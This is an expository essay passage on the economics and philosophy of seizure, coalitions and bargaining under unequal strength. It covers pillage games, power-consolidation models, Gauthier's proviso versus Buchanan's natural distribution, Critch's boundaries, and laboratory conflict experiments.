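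Yee assumes the two sides fight equally well. Suppose a field is worth 10 and a fight does each side 6 worth of harm. An evenly matched intruder would lose 1 on average by fighting, so it stays away. An intruder that wins three fights in four would gain 1.5 on average, so the raider's advantage over the farmer is already enough to break the rule. A much stronger intruder would probably also get hurt less.

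People defending what they hold may make up for some weakness by trying harder. Eswaran and Neary (2014), in *An Economic Theory of the Evolutionary Emergence of Property Rights*, argue that evolution has led people to value a thing more if they hold it or made it, so they put more effort into keeping it than an interloper puts into taking it. That extra effort could well decide a close contest, but it won't save a defender who has almost no chance of winning.

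In *On the Origins of Property Rights* (2006), Hafer shows how stable ownership can also emerge from fighting. Randomly matched pairs compete for productive goods such as land in wars of attrition, in which both sides keep taking losses until one gives up. Neither knows how much the other values the prize or loses by holding out. Over time, the population sorts into stable groups of "haves" and "have-nots", depending on those values and losses. An agent that loses almost nothing by holding out could win any contest it entered, so its neighbours would keep only what it didn't want, much as in the jungle.

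## More than two agents: alliances against the strongest and the concentration of power

The raider beats a lone farmer three times in four. Suppose this is because he is three times as strong, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to its combined strength. He then wins only three times in five against two such farmers fighting together. But if he persuades one farmer to help him rob the other, the pair wins four times in five. A third agent therefore lets the weaker agents ally against the strongest, but also lets the strongest recruit one of them against the other. No court enforces an alliance, so each ally has to consider what the others will do after they have won.

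### Divisions that last without enforcement

Jordan (2006), in *Pillage and Property*, studied alliances when seizure uses up no resources and the stronger side always wins. The same rule holds in the jungle, where strength is a fixed personal rank, but in Jordan's "pillage games" strength belongs to coalitions and can depend on what their members own. A power function π(C, w) gives the power of each coalition C when w lists everyone's wealth. A coalition never becomes weaker by gaining members or wealth, and it becomes stronger if every member gets richer.

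One division of wealth dominates another if the people who would gain from switching to it have more combined power than the people who would lose. Only their power before the switch counts, and anyone whose wealth would stay the same remains neutral. A set of divisions is stable if no division in the set dominates another in it, and every division outside the set is dominated by at least one in it.

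In the simplest case wealth is power, so a coalition's power is the sum of what its members own:

$$\pi(C, w) = \sum_{i \in C} w_i.$$

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo, the three neighbours from the jungle, have 12 sacks between them. The only stable set consists of the first three divisions in the table and the same divisions with the shares assigned to different neighbours.

| Sacks (Ada, Ben, Cleo) | In the stable set? | Reason |
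|---|---|---|
| 12, 0, 0 | Yes | Ben and Cleo have no power |
| 6, 6, 0 | Yes | Ada and Ben are equally strong, and Cleo adds nothing to either side |
| 6, 3, 3 | Yes | Ben and Cleo together match Ada, and they match each other |
| 4, 4, 4 | No | Any two can rob the third and have 6 each |
| 6, 4, 2 | No | Ben can take Cleo's 2 sacks |
| 7, 5, 0 | No | Ada can take everything |

If Ada has 6 sacks and Ben and Cleo have 3 each, Ada and Ben could rob Cleo together and end up with, say, 7 and 5. But Ada would then be stronger than Ben and could take his 5 sacks too, so Ben does better to refuse. Ada would have no reason to help rob Cleo for an even split of 6 and 6, because she already has 6. Cleo keeps her 3 sacks because Ben needs her as a counterweight to Ada. Jordan proved more generally that a stable set consists of the divisions nobody would upset, given shared expectations about what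 would happen next.

This kind of peace is fragile. If mice eat one of Cleo's sacks, Ada's 6 outweigh the remaining 5 and she takes everything. Because the stronger side always wins, only an exact tie deters anyone. The need for a tie can also leave a strong agent with less wealth than the others. Suppose Ada has personal strength worth 6 sacks on top of her wealth. The only stable division that leaves everyone something then gives her 3 sacks and the others 4.5 each, since with any more she could overpower them both.

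*Stable Sets in Majority Pillage Games* (Jordan and Obadia, 2015) analyzes a model in which two agents always beat one, and wealth only decides contests between groups of equal size. With three agents, the only stable divisions give two of them 6 sacks each and the third nothing. One agent can no longer hold all 12 sacks, because the other two would combine to take them.

When power depends on wealth, a group may also turn down a change that would make it richer. Jordan (2009), in *Power and Efficiency in Production Pillage Games*, gives the example of land that would produce more under different owners. The current owners would give it up for compensation, but without the land they might be too weak to enforce payment, so they block the transfer.

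Alliances can also determine who ranks above whom, which is fixed in advance in the jungle model. In *Coalition formation under power relations* (2009), coalitions have a known ranking by power, and a social order emerges from the coalitions that agents form. At least one stable order always exists, whereas some pillage games have no stable set.

### Groups that survive because smaller ones would not

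In 2008 Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled a ruling group, such as a junta, whose members can expel one another. Any coalition stronger than everyone outside it can remove the outsiders for good. Those who remain can then do the same to one another, and none can make a binding promise not to. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) describes this model and builds on it.

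Suppose Ada has strength 5, Ben 4 and Cleo 3, and they share 12 sacks in proportion to strength as long as they keep the peace. Any two can expel the third, but once only two are left, the stronger expels the weaker. Cleo therefore won't ally with either of the others, and Ben won't ally with Ada, so all three stay even though they don't trust each other.

Adding a weak member can destroy this balance. If Dan joins with strength 2, Ben, Cleo and Dan have a combined strength of 9 and can expel Ada. This is safe for them because none of the three is stronger than the other two combined. The group of four is unstable because a smaller group inside it would last.

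Polborn and Polborn give an example of a group of four that lasts, with strengths of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The three weaker members have 21 between them, just enough to expel the strongest, but the member with 11 could then expel the other two. The weakest member is safe because without him the members with 11 and 7 would have only 18 between them, too little to restrain the member with 20.

Equal partners can trust each other more easily. If Ben and Cleo both had strength 4, they could expel Ada and neither could then expel the other. Ben might even gain by destroying a quarter of his strength, leaving him with 3. He and Cleo would then have 6 against Ada's 5, and they could share the 12 sacks equally. Polborn and Polborn mention an extension of the model in which agents can give up strength to commit themselves not to turn on an ally.

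### Joining an alliance that will break up

Polborn and Polborn replace the assumption that the stronger side always wins with the ratio form of the contest success function, which gives the weaker side a chance of winning. They also let one agent attack another alone, and the third can then join either side or wait. Fighting destroys nothing, and no agent can hand over resources to avoid a fight.

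Allies who win can expect to fight each other next. At a decisiveness of m = 2, Ada beats Ben 61 per cent of the time but gets only 56 per cent of the grain if they share it in peace, so she attacks. The same is true of any two unequal survivors when m is above 1. (When m is below 1, the weaker one gains by attacking.)

Even so, an alliance can be worth joining. Suppose all three neighbours are equally strong and m is 2. Two allies beat the third four times in five, then fight each other at even odds. Each ally therefore expects 0.8 × 0.5 × 12 = 4.8 sacks, compared with 4 in peace.

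When the neighbours' strengths are 5, 4 and 3, the outcome depends on m. The table gives each neighbour's average number of sacks, counting both rounds of fighting.

| | Peace | Ada and Ben attack Cleo (m = 2) | Ben attacks Ada and Cleo joins him (m = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 4 | 4.2 | 10.2 |
| Cleo | 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

At m = 2, Ben would rather ally with Cleo against Ada, which would bring him 5.1 sacks. But Cleo declines because she could expect only 2.9 sacks from this alliance, slightly less than in peace. Ben then does better to help Ada against Cleo, even though Ada will probably defeat him afterwards. Cleo's fear of Ben thus prevents the two weaker agents from allying, which benefits Ada, the strongest.

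At m = 8, nobody would agree to an alliance beforehand, but Ben can push Cleo into one by attacking Ada alone. If Cleo waits, she will probably have to face Ada next and can expect only 0.3 sacks, compared with 1.0 if she joins Ben. She would have preferred peace, but Ben's attack has ruled it out. So the group, which was safe when the stronger side always won, is no longer safe when the stronger side almost always wins and one agent can start a fight alone.

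Polborn and Polborn had in mind Soviet politics after Lenin's death in 1924. Stalin allied with Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky, and then with Bukharin and others against Kamenev and Zinoviev, while Trotsky stayed out of that conflict. Stalin then removed Trotsky, and later Bukharin.

Lasting peace among three agents is rare in this model. It requires a moderate m and substantial differences in strength, and it almost never occurs above about m = 20. The model probably overstates how often peace lasts, since it assumes that an agent who decides not to attack can count on the others not to attack either.

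Destructive wars can make peace less likely among three sides, although they often make it more likely between two. Suppose the neighbours' peaceful shares are 6, 4.8 and 1.2 sacks and m is 2.2. If fighting destroys nothing, the peace holds. Now suppose fights between evenly matched sides are the most destructive, so a fight between Ada and Ben would destroy 38 per cent of the grain and one between Ada and Cleo only 3 per cent. Ada attacks Cleo, and Ben lets her because he knows that Ada would lose too much by fighting him.

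### Why size matters

In these models strength is either fixed or follows directly from wealth. Papazyan (2024), in *Power Consolidation in Groups*, lets it build up over time. In each period, N agents inherit power from their predecessors, some of it wears away, and they can pay to build more, up to a limit. They then compete for a prize worth 1. Agent i, with power $x_i$, wins with probability

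$$p_i = \frac{e^{k x_i}}{\sum_j e^{k x_j}},$$

which is the difference form for many agents, with k measuring decisiveness.

A small increase in power raises an agent's chance of winning by $k\,p_i(1-p_i)$ per unit. This gain is largest when the agent is about as strong as all its rivals together, and small when it is far ahead or far behind. A few agents with similar power therefore all have good reason to keep building. Papazyan also assumes convex costs, meaning that building fast costs disproportionately more than building slowly. This prevents any of them from racing ahead, so they all reach the limit on power and stay equal. If one agent starts far enough ahead, the others gain too little from building and let their power decay, which leaves the leader as a dictator. If a few start close together and ahead of the rest, they become an oligarchy.

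In a large group, even equals face overwhelming competition. Each wins with probability 1/N, so equality can last only if

$$k\,\frac{N-1}{N^2} > c,$$

where c is the marginal cost of maintaining full power. With k = 5, the left side falls from 1.25 in a group of two to 0.45 in a group of ten and 0.29 in a group of sixteen. If c is 0.3, equality can last among fifteen agents but not among sixteen. Doubling k raises the limit to 32. Making power more effective thus helps equality survive in larger groups, although one might expect it to favour whoever is already strong.

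Dictatorship has no such limit on size if agents can accumulate enough power. A larger group has more rivals who might get lucky, so the dictator builds more power. If c stays at 0.3 however much power the dictator has, he wins 94 per cent of the time whatever the size of the group. He needs only about twice as much power against a hundred others as against two. Papazyan offers this as an explanation for the "iron law of oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's term for the tendency of large organisations to come under the control of a few.

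Papazyan's agents live for only one period, but the results are similar for agents who look ahead, provided they aren't extremely patient. Extremely patient agents would all make the sacrifices needed to reach the limit, and equality would be the only stable outcome. The model also leaves out alliances. A hundred agents who are each too weak to resist alone might well manage it together, so the result may not apply to groups that can organise protective associations. Experimenters have studied such associations in the laboratory.

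### One agent stronger than all the rest combined

Suppose Ada has strength 7, Ben 3 and Cleo 2. Ben and Cleo together are no longer stronger than Ada, and the models differ on what she does.

| Model | What decides a struggle | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | The stronger side always wins, at no cost | Ada takes everything |
| Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin | The stronger side always wins and expels the losers | Ada expels Ben and Cleo |
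| Polborn and Polborn | Chance, by the ratio form, and losers are out for good | If m is above 1, Ada attacks both and may lose |
| Papazyan | Chance, by the difference form, with costly power and repeated contests | If Ada's lead is large, the others stop building power; if it is small, they may catch up |

In a pillage game where wealth is power, Ben and Cleo would be safe if they had started with as much as Ada. But if Ada's personal strength gives her more power than all the wealth would, the only stable division gives her everything, regardless of how the wealth was divided at the start.

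The chance of losing doesn't deter Ada much in Polborn and Polborn's model. At m = 2 she beats the other two together 66 per cent of the time, so attacking gives her 7.9 sacks on average, compared with 7 in peace. A fight would have to destroy about 12 per cent of the grain to deter her. For an agent a hundred times as strong as the rest combined, destroying 1 per cent would be enough, because it already receives 99 per cent of the grain in peace. The threshold is this low only because the model divides the grain by strength. If an agent that strong had only half the grain, it could nearly double its holdings by attacking, and a fight would have to destroy almost half of the grain to deter it.

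## Whether lasting agreement needs a baseline of non-coercion

An agent stronger than all the others combined can get almost any terms it wants, but it is less clear that the others will keep to those terms once the fighting stops. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that rational people keep a bargain only if it starts from a non-coercion baseline, a disagreement point that excludes all gains made by force or threat. The economist James Buchanan had argued in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) that bargains start from whatever people can hold by force, and change as their strength changes. In the example of the farmer and the raider, the dispute is over 7 sacks of grain.

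### Where the bargaining starts

Every social contract theory has to describe the situation people are in before they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to what bargaining theory calls the "no agreement position". The philosopher Paul Viminitz distinguishes having no agreement with somebody from having nothing to do with them. Suppose the raider keeps goats that drink from the stream above the farm. The farmer would grow 11 sacks if the raider didn't exist. With the goats there he grows 10, although the two have never agreed or quarrelled about anything.

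What happens without an agreement also depends on how people behave. Buchanan started from the outcome when the sides don't cooperate and each takes and defends whatever is worth the effort, which in the running example means a fight over the crop. Nash and Harsanyi started from the threat point, where both sides carry out their most effective threats.

Gauthier's baseline derives from John Locke, who held that people may take land from the commons if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick read this as a rule against making other people worse off. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, explains that Gauthier found this too strict, since people sometimes can't avoid harming others without harming themselves. Gauthier's own version, which he called the proviso, prohibits "bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". To apply it, we compare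 how each person fares with how they would have fared in the other's absence.

The raider breaks Gauthier's proviso if he takes the farmer's crop, because without the farmer there would be no crop to take. He can still water his goats, since he would do that anyway. In Gauthier's example, someone upstream dumps waste in a river and kills fish that a neighbour downstream would have caught. The polluter is no better off than he would be alone, so he hasn't taken advantage of anybody. Under the proviso, the farmer therefore starts at 10 sacks, not 11.

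| Starting point | Before a deal (farmer, raider) | After an equal split of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction at all | 11 and 0 | 12.5 and 1.5 |
| Gauthier's proviso | 10 and 0 | 12 and 2 |
| Uncooperative play | 2 and 6 | 5 and 9 |
| Threat to burn the farm | −7 and −1 | 4 and 10 |

(Gauthier divided the gains by a different rule, which keeps the largest relative concession as small as possible. With freely transferable grain it gives the same results.)

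The proviso excludes only what people gained by making someone else worse off, so they still bargain as unequals. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, compares each bargainer to someone arriving with a knapsack of natural assets, whose contents are not up for discussion. A gifted farmer therefore starts with more than a clumsy one.

### The masters and the slaves

Gauthier introduces the problem with a story about masters who force slaves to work. Coercion is expensive for the masters and painful for the slaves. Both groups would be better off if the slaves promised to serve willingly and the masters got rid of their whips, so they make that bargain. The former slaves then see no reason to go on serving.

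The argument behind the story has four steps:

- The slaves agreed to serve only because the masters could force them to.
- The agreement puts an end to the force.
- Without it, the former slaves have no reason to keep the part of the bargain that force produced.
- The masters can foresee this, so if they want willing cooperation they have to offer terms that don't depend on force. In other words, they have to accept the proviso.

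If the raider gives up his weapons, the farmer still has reason to pay him 2 sacks for his help, but no longer has reason to pay the 7 sacks of tribute. According to Torek, Gauthier argued against Buchanan that continued tribute would let a predator keep profiting from predation he had given up, and would encourage others to prey on people as a first step in bargaining with them.

Whether a coerced agreement lasts depends largely on whether the raider has destroyed his weapons or kept them. If he has kept them and the farmer stops paying tribute, the raider can help with the harvest for 2 sacks or fight for an average of 6, so he does better to fight. Gauthier replied to Buchanan that the threat to return to conflict is unreal because a return would benefit nobody. That is true compared with the original deal, which gave the raider 9 sacks, but not once the farmer has stopped paying. The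 farmer can see this, and he does better to keep paying and have 5 sacks than to fight and have 2. Similarly, former slaves have reason to go on serving if their masters can soon rehire the overseers. In the earlier calculation for repeated dealings, patient parties could sustain the coerced division between raider and farmer.

Gauthier would be right about the threat if the raider's help were worth a good deal more. Write V for the harvest when the two work together. Under the proviso, the raider gets half of what his help adds, so he prefers those terms to a fight if

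$$\tfrac{1}{2}(V - 10) > 6,$$

which means a harvest of more than 22 sacks. At 24 sacks, the raider earns 7 by helping and has no reason to go back to the shed. At 14 he does.

Suppose the raider can't keep weapons in reserve, because disarming means melting them down. The farmer would then stop paying tribute, as the argument requires. But the raider can foresee that too, and he would get only 2 sacks after disarming, compared with 6 by fighting. He therefore keeps his weapons and makes no deal, unless the harvest would again be more than 22 sacks. So the last step of the argument works only for a strong agent that gains more from cooperation than from force.

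Gauthier saw part of this difficulty. He distinguished complying with an agreement from acquiescing in one, and allowed that the weak may do better to acquiesce when the strong would lose by accepting the proviso. He also held that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable, and that it depends on ideologies, entrenched history and differences in technology. These undermine the equal rationality his argument assumes. He wrote that morals "arise in and from the rational agreement of equals", a condition that isn't met when a raider has better weapons than the other party.

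A bargain that includes tribute needs some force in the background, so the masters can cut costs by dismissing many of the overseers, but they can't dismiss all of them.

### Refusing to take part in unfair deals

Another of Gauthier's arguments doesn't depend on disarmament. He thought people can choose a lasting disposition for dealing with others, and that others have a reasonable chance of recognising it. A narrowly compliant person takes part only in schemes that give her at least a fair share, while a broadly compliant person takes part in anything that leaves her better off than no cooperation would. Holding out for most of the gains pays if everybody is broadly compliant, but not if everybody is narrowly compliant, because then nobody will work with a person who does it.

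Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman noticed that people would rather let someone else refuse unfair terms. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, illustrates their objection with a numerical example. Three people can each get a payoff of 5 by cooperating fairly. The table shows what happens if one of them insists on an unfairly large share.

| The other two | Their payoffs | Payoff of the greedy one |
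|---|---|---|
| Both narrow | 2 and 2 | 0 |
| One narrow, one broad | 2 and 3 | 4 |
| Both broad | 3 and 3 | 6 |

A single narrowly compliant person is enough to make greed unprofitable, since the greedy person then gets 4 instead of 5. But once someone is greedy, each of the other two gains 1 by being broadly compliant, whatever the third person does. Broadly compliant people benefit from the deterrence, while narrowly compliant people bear the loss it requires. With four people, Koons finds a case structured like a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people both become broadly compliant although both would be better off staying narrowly compliant.

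His solution is for fair-minded people to shun the broadly compliant as well as the greedy, and to deal only with people who have exactly the same disposition, including the willingness to shun. In a group of three such people, anyone who becomes broadly compliant now gets 0 instead of 5. Under a milder rule proposed by Peter Danielson, people avoid the broadly compliant but still deal with those who are narrowly compliant in Gauthier's original sense. Koons thinks this rule is unstable because those narrowly compliant people can again leave the shunning to others.

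The stricter disposition can preserve a fair society but can't make an unfair one fair, because two greedy people and one broadly compliant person are also in equilibrium, with payoffs of 4, 4 and 1.

A more serious limitation here is that the table assumes a person gets nothing if nobody will work with him. If he could instead seize more than 5 from the people who shun him, he would do better by being greedy even when everybody else was narrow. The raider is in this position, because the fight that follows if others refuse to work with him is worth 6 sacks to him, while the fair terms are worth only 2.

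### Fairness as something to coordinate on

People who refuse unfair deals also need to agree on what is fair. Koons describes this as a coordination problem. Suppose one standard of fairness gives two players 3 and 2, another gives them 2 and 3, and they get nothing if each insists on a different one. Both do better under either standard than with no agreement, so they tend to settle on whichever stands out, often the one people already follow. A society may therefore keep an arbitrary standard for a long time.

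One argument for the proviso is that it removes a reason to arm. In Koons's example, two people get 3 each if neither preys on the other and 2 each if both do. If shares reflect what people could win by force, a lone predator gets 4 and the victim gets 1. Both then prey on each other and end up with 2 each. Under the proviso, predation doesn't improve anyone's terms, so they can live in peace and get 3 each.

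Koons accepts this as a reason not to reward arms, but not as a reason to adopt the proviso. The parties could base their shares on an imaginary state of nature in which nobody had spent anything on weapons or defences, but people kept their natural strength and talents. Nobody would then gain by arming, and the strong would still get more. If the raider wins three fights in four because he is big and quick, the starting point would still be 2 and 6.

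Self-interest therefore gives both sides a reason to stop buying weapons, but it doesn't give the stronger side a reason to ignore its strength. This seems to me the most damaging objection to deriving the proviso from self-interest. Koons's alternative also has a weakness. He says a workable standard has to be simple and easy to apply with limited information, but estimating who would win an imaginary fight without weapons is neither.

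The weak have more leverage when there are several of them. Koons considers one strong but unproductive person facing two weak, productive ones. If the three share according to strength, the strong person gets 3 and the weak get 1 each. If they follow the proviso, he gets 2 and the weak get 3 each. If the two weak people shut him out, they get 2 each and he gets nothing. They can therefore refuse any division based on strength, and he has to give way.

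Koons concludes from this that strength should still count, but that nobody can claim so much that the others would do better without him. Suppose two farmers could grow 24 sacks alone and 28 with the raider's help. The raider could claim at most 4 sacks. In the book, Gauthier had said only that a person's claim can't extend to gains that others produce without him, but he adopted a limit similar to Koons's in later replies to critics. In a large society, where one more person usually adds little, this limit keeps each person's share close to what they contribute, and the choice of starting point matters much less.

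But groups can also use the same method against the weak. In another of Koons's examples, the fair division among three people is 2 each. If two of them first commit to bargaining as a bloc, the same rule gives them 3 each and leaves the third with 1.5. Koons thinks autocracies work this way. A ruler forms an inner circle, the inner circle makes a deal with the army, and together they impose terms on everyone else. Such arrangements may be unstable, because outsiders can try to tempt members away.

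All of this requires that the others can shut the strong person out. Ben and Cleo can't do that to Ada once she is stronger than both of them together.

### What the proviso allows

The proviso would permit some plainly coercive arrangements even if everybody accepted it. In *Providing for Rights*, Hubin and Lambeth (1988) imagine a cruel slave owner in a place where the only other owner is crueller still. If the first owner weren't there, his slaves would belong to the second. His presence therefore makes them better off, so he doesn't violate the proviso.

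The bandits who stay in Olson's account could use the same defence. If a roving gang would otherwise take everything, a raider who takes 7 of a farmer's 10 sacks leaves the farmer better off than he would be without the raider. When there are several raiders, each can justify his own taking by pointing to what the others would take.

Hubin and Lambeth also complain that the proviso lets people do enormous harm to others to avoid a small loss to themselves. In other cases it forbids too much. For example, it prohibits a bounty hunter from making a living by returning offenders to their victims for punishment, because he gains by making the offenders worse off. Gauthier could reply that the proviso applies only where nobody has yet done anything unjust. But then it doesn't cover how a farmer may treat a raider who has already attacked.

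The proviso also gives the farmer a weaker claim to his crop than it first appears, because he didn't make the land. Suppose the raider would have grown 3 sacks on the same field if the farmer had never come. On Torek's reading, the raider may take 3 sacks without compensation, since this only makes him as well off as he would have been without the farmer. The starting point becomes 7 and 3, and the deal becomes 9 and 5, so the farmer gets 9 sacks instead of 12 even though no force counts in the raider's favour.

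Gauthier tried to derive full ownership from the benefits of secure property. In his example, Eve fences off part of an island that several families use in common. Because nobody else can use her plot, she has reason to farm it intensively. She then needs less land, so the others have more, and they also have somebody new to trade with. Gauthier concludes that anyone who interferes with her plot violates the proviso. Torek replies that a neighbour could take some of her crop and compensate her fully for her work and her plans for it. She would then be no worse off than if he were absent, even if she would have asked a higher price.

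Lehning asks why people should enter a bargain with rights that nobody agreed to, and suggests two contracts, one to settle who owns what and another to divide the gains from cooperation. Gauthier holds that rights must come before agreement, because people need something to bargain with. Lehning's suggestion doesn't avoid this difficulty, since the contract about ownership also needs a starting point, and a raider would want that starting point to be 2 and 6.

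Gauthier also argued that a person would choose the proviso if she wanted to do as well as possible but didn't know who she was. She couldn't plan to benefit at other people's expense, since she might be one of those people. This is a good argument that the proviso is impartial, but it doesn't give the raider a reason to accept it, because he knows which of the two he is. In 2013, looking back on the book, Gauthier argued that people should live by the terms they would have agreed to, because doing so brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. Many people would find that attractive, but an agent that cares only about grain would need some other reason to accept those terms.

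### Agreements that follow strength

Buchanan's starting point for agreement includes the effects of force. In his simplest model, there are two people and one good, which falls from the sky on each of them in fixed amounts. Each can put effort into taking what fell on the other and into guarding their own. Eventually neither can gain by changing their effort, and Buchanan calls the result the natural distribution. According to Econlib's summary, everybody then agrees to a "disarmament contract" from this distribution and promises not to prey on others. Both people save the effort they were putting into attack and defence.

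Buchanan allowed for large inequalities in the natural distribution. *Something Troubling in James Buchanan's Theory* (Lemieux, 2014) quotes him as saying that one side may have to hand over goods before the two can agree on who owns what. In the running example, this transfer is tribute, and Buchanan treats it as part of what one side gives up for peace.

Schmidt-Trenz (1989), in *The state of nature in the shadow of contract formation*, points out that the size of the tribute depends on which part of Buchanan's book one follows. In one part, Buchanan has people keep what they produce unless somebody would prefer anarchy, in which case the others give that person just enough to change their mind. If the farmer grows 10 sacks and the raider does not help, the farmer hands over about 6. Elsewhere, Buchanan links the whole distribution of rights to people's relative positions in the state of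 nature. Schmidt-Trenz interprets this as the Nash bargaining solution, which gives the raider 7 sacks.

The same ambiguity affects what happens when relative strength changes. Buchanan expected people to renegotiate their rights as the natural distribution changed. Suppose the farmer and the raider have agreed on 5 and 9 sacks, and the raider then grows old, so that each would win a fight half the time. A new agreement would give them 7 sacks each. If every change in relative strength reopens the bargain, the farmer can ask for 7. If people renegotiate only when somebody would prefer anarchy, the old terms still hold, because the farmer expects only 4 sacks from a fight. He would prefer to fight only once his chance of winning exceeded 5/8, when he would expect more than 5 sacks.

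Buchanan's account is therefore compatible with long periods in which the terms of an agreement don't reflect the parties' relative strength. It also fits unequal agents better than Gauthier's does, because neither side has to accept less than it could get by fighting.

Schmidt-Trenz found a deeper problem: people's behaviour in the state of nature depends on the deal they expect to make afterwards. In his example, two people each divide 6 units of effort between producing, attacking and defending. An attack that is stronger than the other person's defence takes everything that person has produced. If both simply want to consume as much as possible, there are four equilibria. In each, both people split their effort between production and attack, and each ends up with 2 or 3 units. In peace they could have had 6 each.

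Suppose they now realise that they can make an agreement and that they will split the surplus equally. As in Nash's model of threats, only the difference between their payoffs without a deal then matters, so making the other person poorer is as useful as making oneself richer. The unique equilibrium is now for both to put all their effort into attack and produce nothing, which neither would have chosen for the sake of consumption. The natural distribution falls to zero for both. (They then agree on 6 each, because they are equally strong.)

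If the natural distribution depends on which bargaining rule people expect, it can't serve as the independent test Buchanan wanted. He proposed to judge whether an existing set of rights is legitimate by asking whether people could have agreed to it starting from that distribution. Schmidt-Trenz concludes that almost any set of rights might be justifiable under some bargaining theory. His result also supports Gauthier's complaint that letting people bargain from what they gained by predation encourages them to prey on each other first.

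### Agents too weak to bargain

The choice between Gauthier and Buchanan may make no difference to very weak agents. Buchanan's theory leaves them with little because they would have little in the natural distribution. According to Econlib's *Limits of Liberty Reading Guide* (2019), Buchanan thought it conceptually possible for people to give up even their "personhood" in exchange for less fighting, in effect agreeing to become slaves.

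The proviso appears to protect the weak better, since it starts the farmer at 10 sacks however strong the raider is, but this protection lasts only while the strong need the weak. On Gauthier's account, as Torek stresses, rational people accept the proviso only as far as they expect to benefit from cooperation. If the raider learns to farm the land just as well alone, he gains nothing by cooperating with the farmer and has no reason to accept the proviso.

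In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we would be "bound by the laws of humanity" to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could have no property. In his view, justice exists because it is useful to people who need each other's restraint, and we would not need theirs.

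Hume added that Europeans had been tempted to see American Indians in this way and had abandoned all restraints of justice, and even of humanity, toward them. Strong agents evidently can't be relied on to judge fairly who is too weak to be owed justice, or to treat those they exclude gently.

Many philosophers take the conclusion as a reason to reject the idea that morality rests on mutual advantage. Newborns, people with severe disabilities and animals may have nothing to offer in exchange for being left alone, but they can still suffer. Gauthier accepted that his theory doesn't cover all of them. Other philosophers hold that a contract accounts for only part of morality, or change the contract so that strength doesn't affect it. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own abilities or position. Lehning explains that Rawls also saw no sense in asking what someone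 would have had outside society and adjusting their share to match.

These theories give the weak a moral claim even when they aren't useful to the strong, but only by assuming that the strong care about fairness or other people's welfare. An agent that cares about neither can understand the theories and still take the grain.

### Boundaries as the starting point

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, suggests that we can find the disagreement point by looking at what separates one living system from another, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall or a national border. Critch argues that a fixed disagreement point makes sense only if something protects it from what happens during the talks. People who fail to agree on a sale can usually go home and carry on as before. But if one of them has made an unacceptable threat, the other may go to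 the police, so the first person's prospects after the talks depend on how he behaved in them.

To find the disagreement point, Critch first asks whether a physically strong boundary already protects each party. If it doesn't, a social convention might. If neither does, we can ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which of them they would be. A farmer starts from 10 sacks if he has a wall the raider can't climb, or if his neighbours all respect fences. Otherwise only the hypothetical agreement is left, and the raider can ignore it for the same reason he can ignore Gauthier's.

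The proposal explains why starting points that ignore force work well in ordinary bargaining, where walls, customs and courts already limit the use of force. It also identifies what would need protection when agents are very unequal, but it does not provide a way to protect it. Critch sees human extinction from AI largely as a question of whether such boundaries can hold, including those around human bodies, minds and territory.

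Critch presents boundaries as a concept missing from utility theory and game theory. In a comment on the post, Jan Kulveit objected that researchers in other fields, including Karl Friston, had been studying the boundaries of living systems for years. Critch agreed but replied that little of this work had reached economics or game theory.

Where a boundary runs can also be unclear. The farmer's fence encloses the field but not the stream that waters it, and Torek's raider would dispute the field as well. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, suggested that agents have a series of boundaries. When they can't agree on a bargain that respects one boundary, the conflict escalates, and they may try again behind a tighter, less comfortable one. The farmer might bargain first over the field, then the barn, then the house, with a worse disagreement point each time.

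## What people and language models do in experiments

Most models of seizure assume that agents calculate correctly and care only about what they end up with. Economists test these assumptions by paying volunteers, usually students, to play games in which they can take each other's money. More recently, researchers have had language models play such games.

### Producing and taking

Durham and colleagues ran 24 experiments with 279 people to test Hirshleifer's paradox of power, the tendency of poorer sides to gain on richer ones. Players divided their resources between producing income and fighting over it. They would fight a good deal if each did what was best for themselves given the other's choice, but would fight less and have more to share if they acted for their joint benefit.

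People came much closer to the selfish prediction, and the results supported the paradox. But they fought somewhat less than selfish players would have. They cooperated more when they kept the same partner, and more in the sixteenth round than on average across the experiment, so some seem to have been learning to trust each other.

Some people do carry out threats that fail Selten's test, like the farmer's plan to plough his crop under. In an experiment by Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, players who met only once also chose between producing and taking, and in one version the loser could destroy resources that the winner was about to collect. Players can then put less effort into taking, which leaves more in total. When the same people kept meeting, some groups stopped fighting, often after a lot of fighting at the start. They first had to show, at some loss to themselves, that they wanted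 peace.

Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, let people choose between production and protection before they bargained. If the talks failed, the winner of a fight took everything. Most people spent too much on preparing for a fight, and many then compromised even when fighting would have brought them more. Standard models don't predict this behavior.

### Unequal strength and failed talks

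Experiments seem to disagree on whether a gap in strength leads to more fighting. In *When Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2013), 180 students competed in pairs for a prize of 100 francs, the experiment's currency. Players spent francs to improve their odds of winning, and each franc the stronger player spent counted 1.5 or 4 times as much as one from the weaker player. In half the sessions, the two could avoid the contest by agreeing to flip a coin for the prize.

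The coin flip was worth 50 francs to each player on average. At 1.5 to 1, the stronger player could expect only 36 from a contest, so both should have chosen the coin. At 4 to 1, the stronger player could expect 64 and should always have refused. The model therefore predicts no fights in the first case and a fight every time in the second. In fact, the more evenly matched pairs fought 40 per cent of the time and the unequal pairs 63 per cent. The stronger player usually started the fight, and both sides spent more on it than predicted. (Overspending is common. Kimbrough and colleagues cite a review that found it in 28 of 30 such experiments.)

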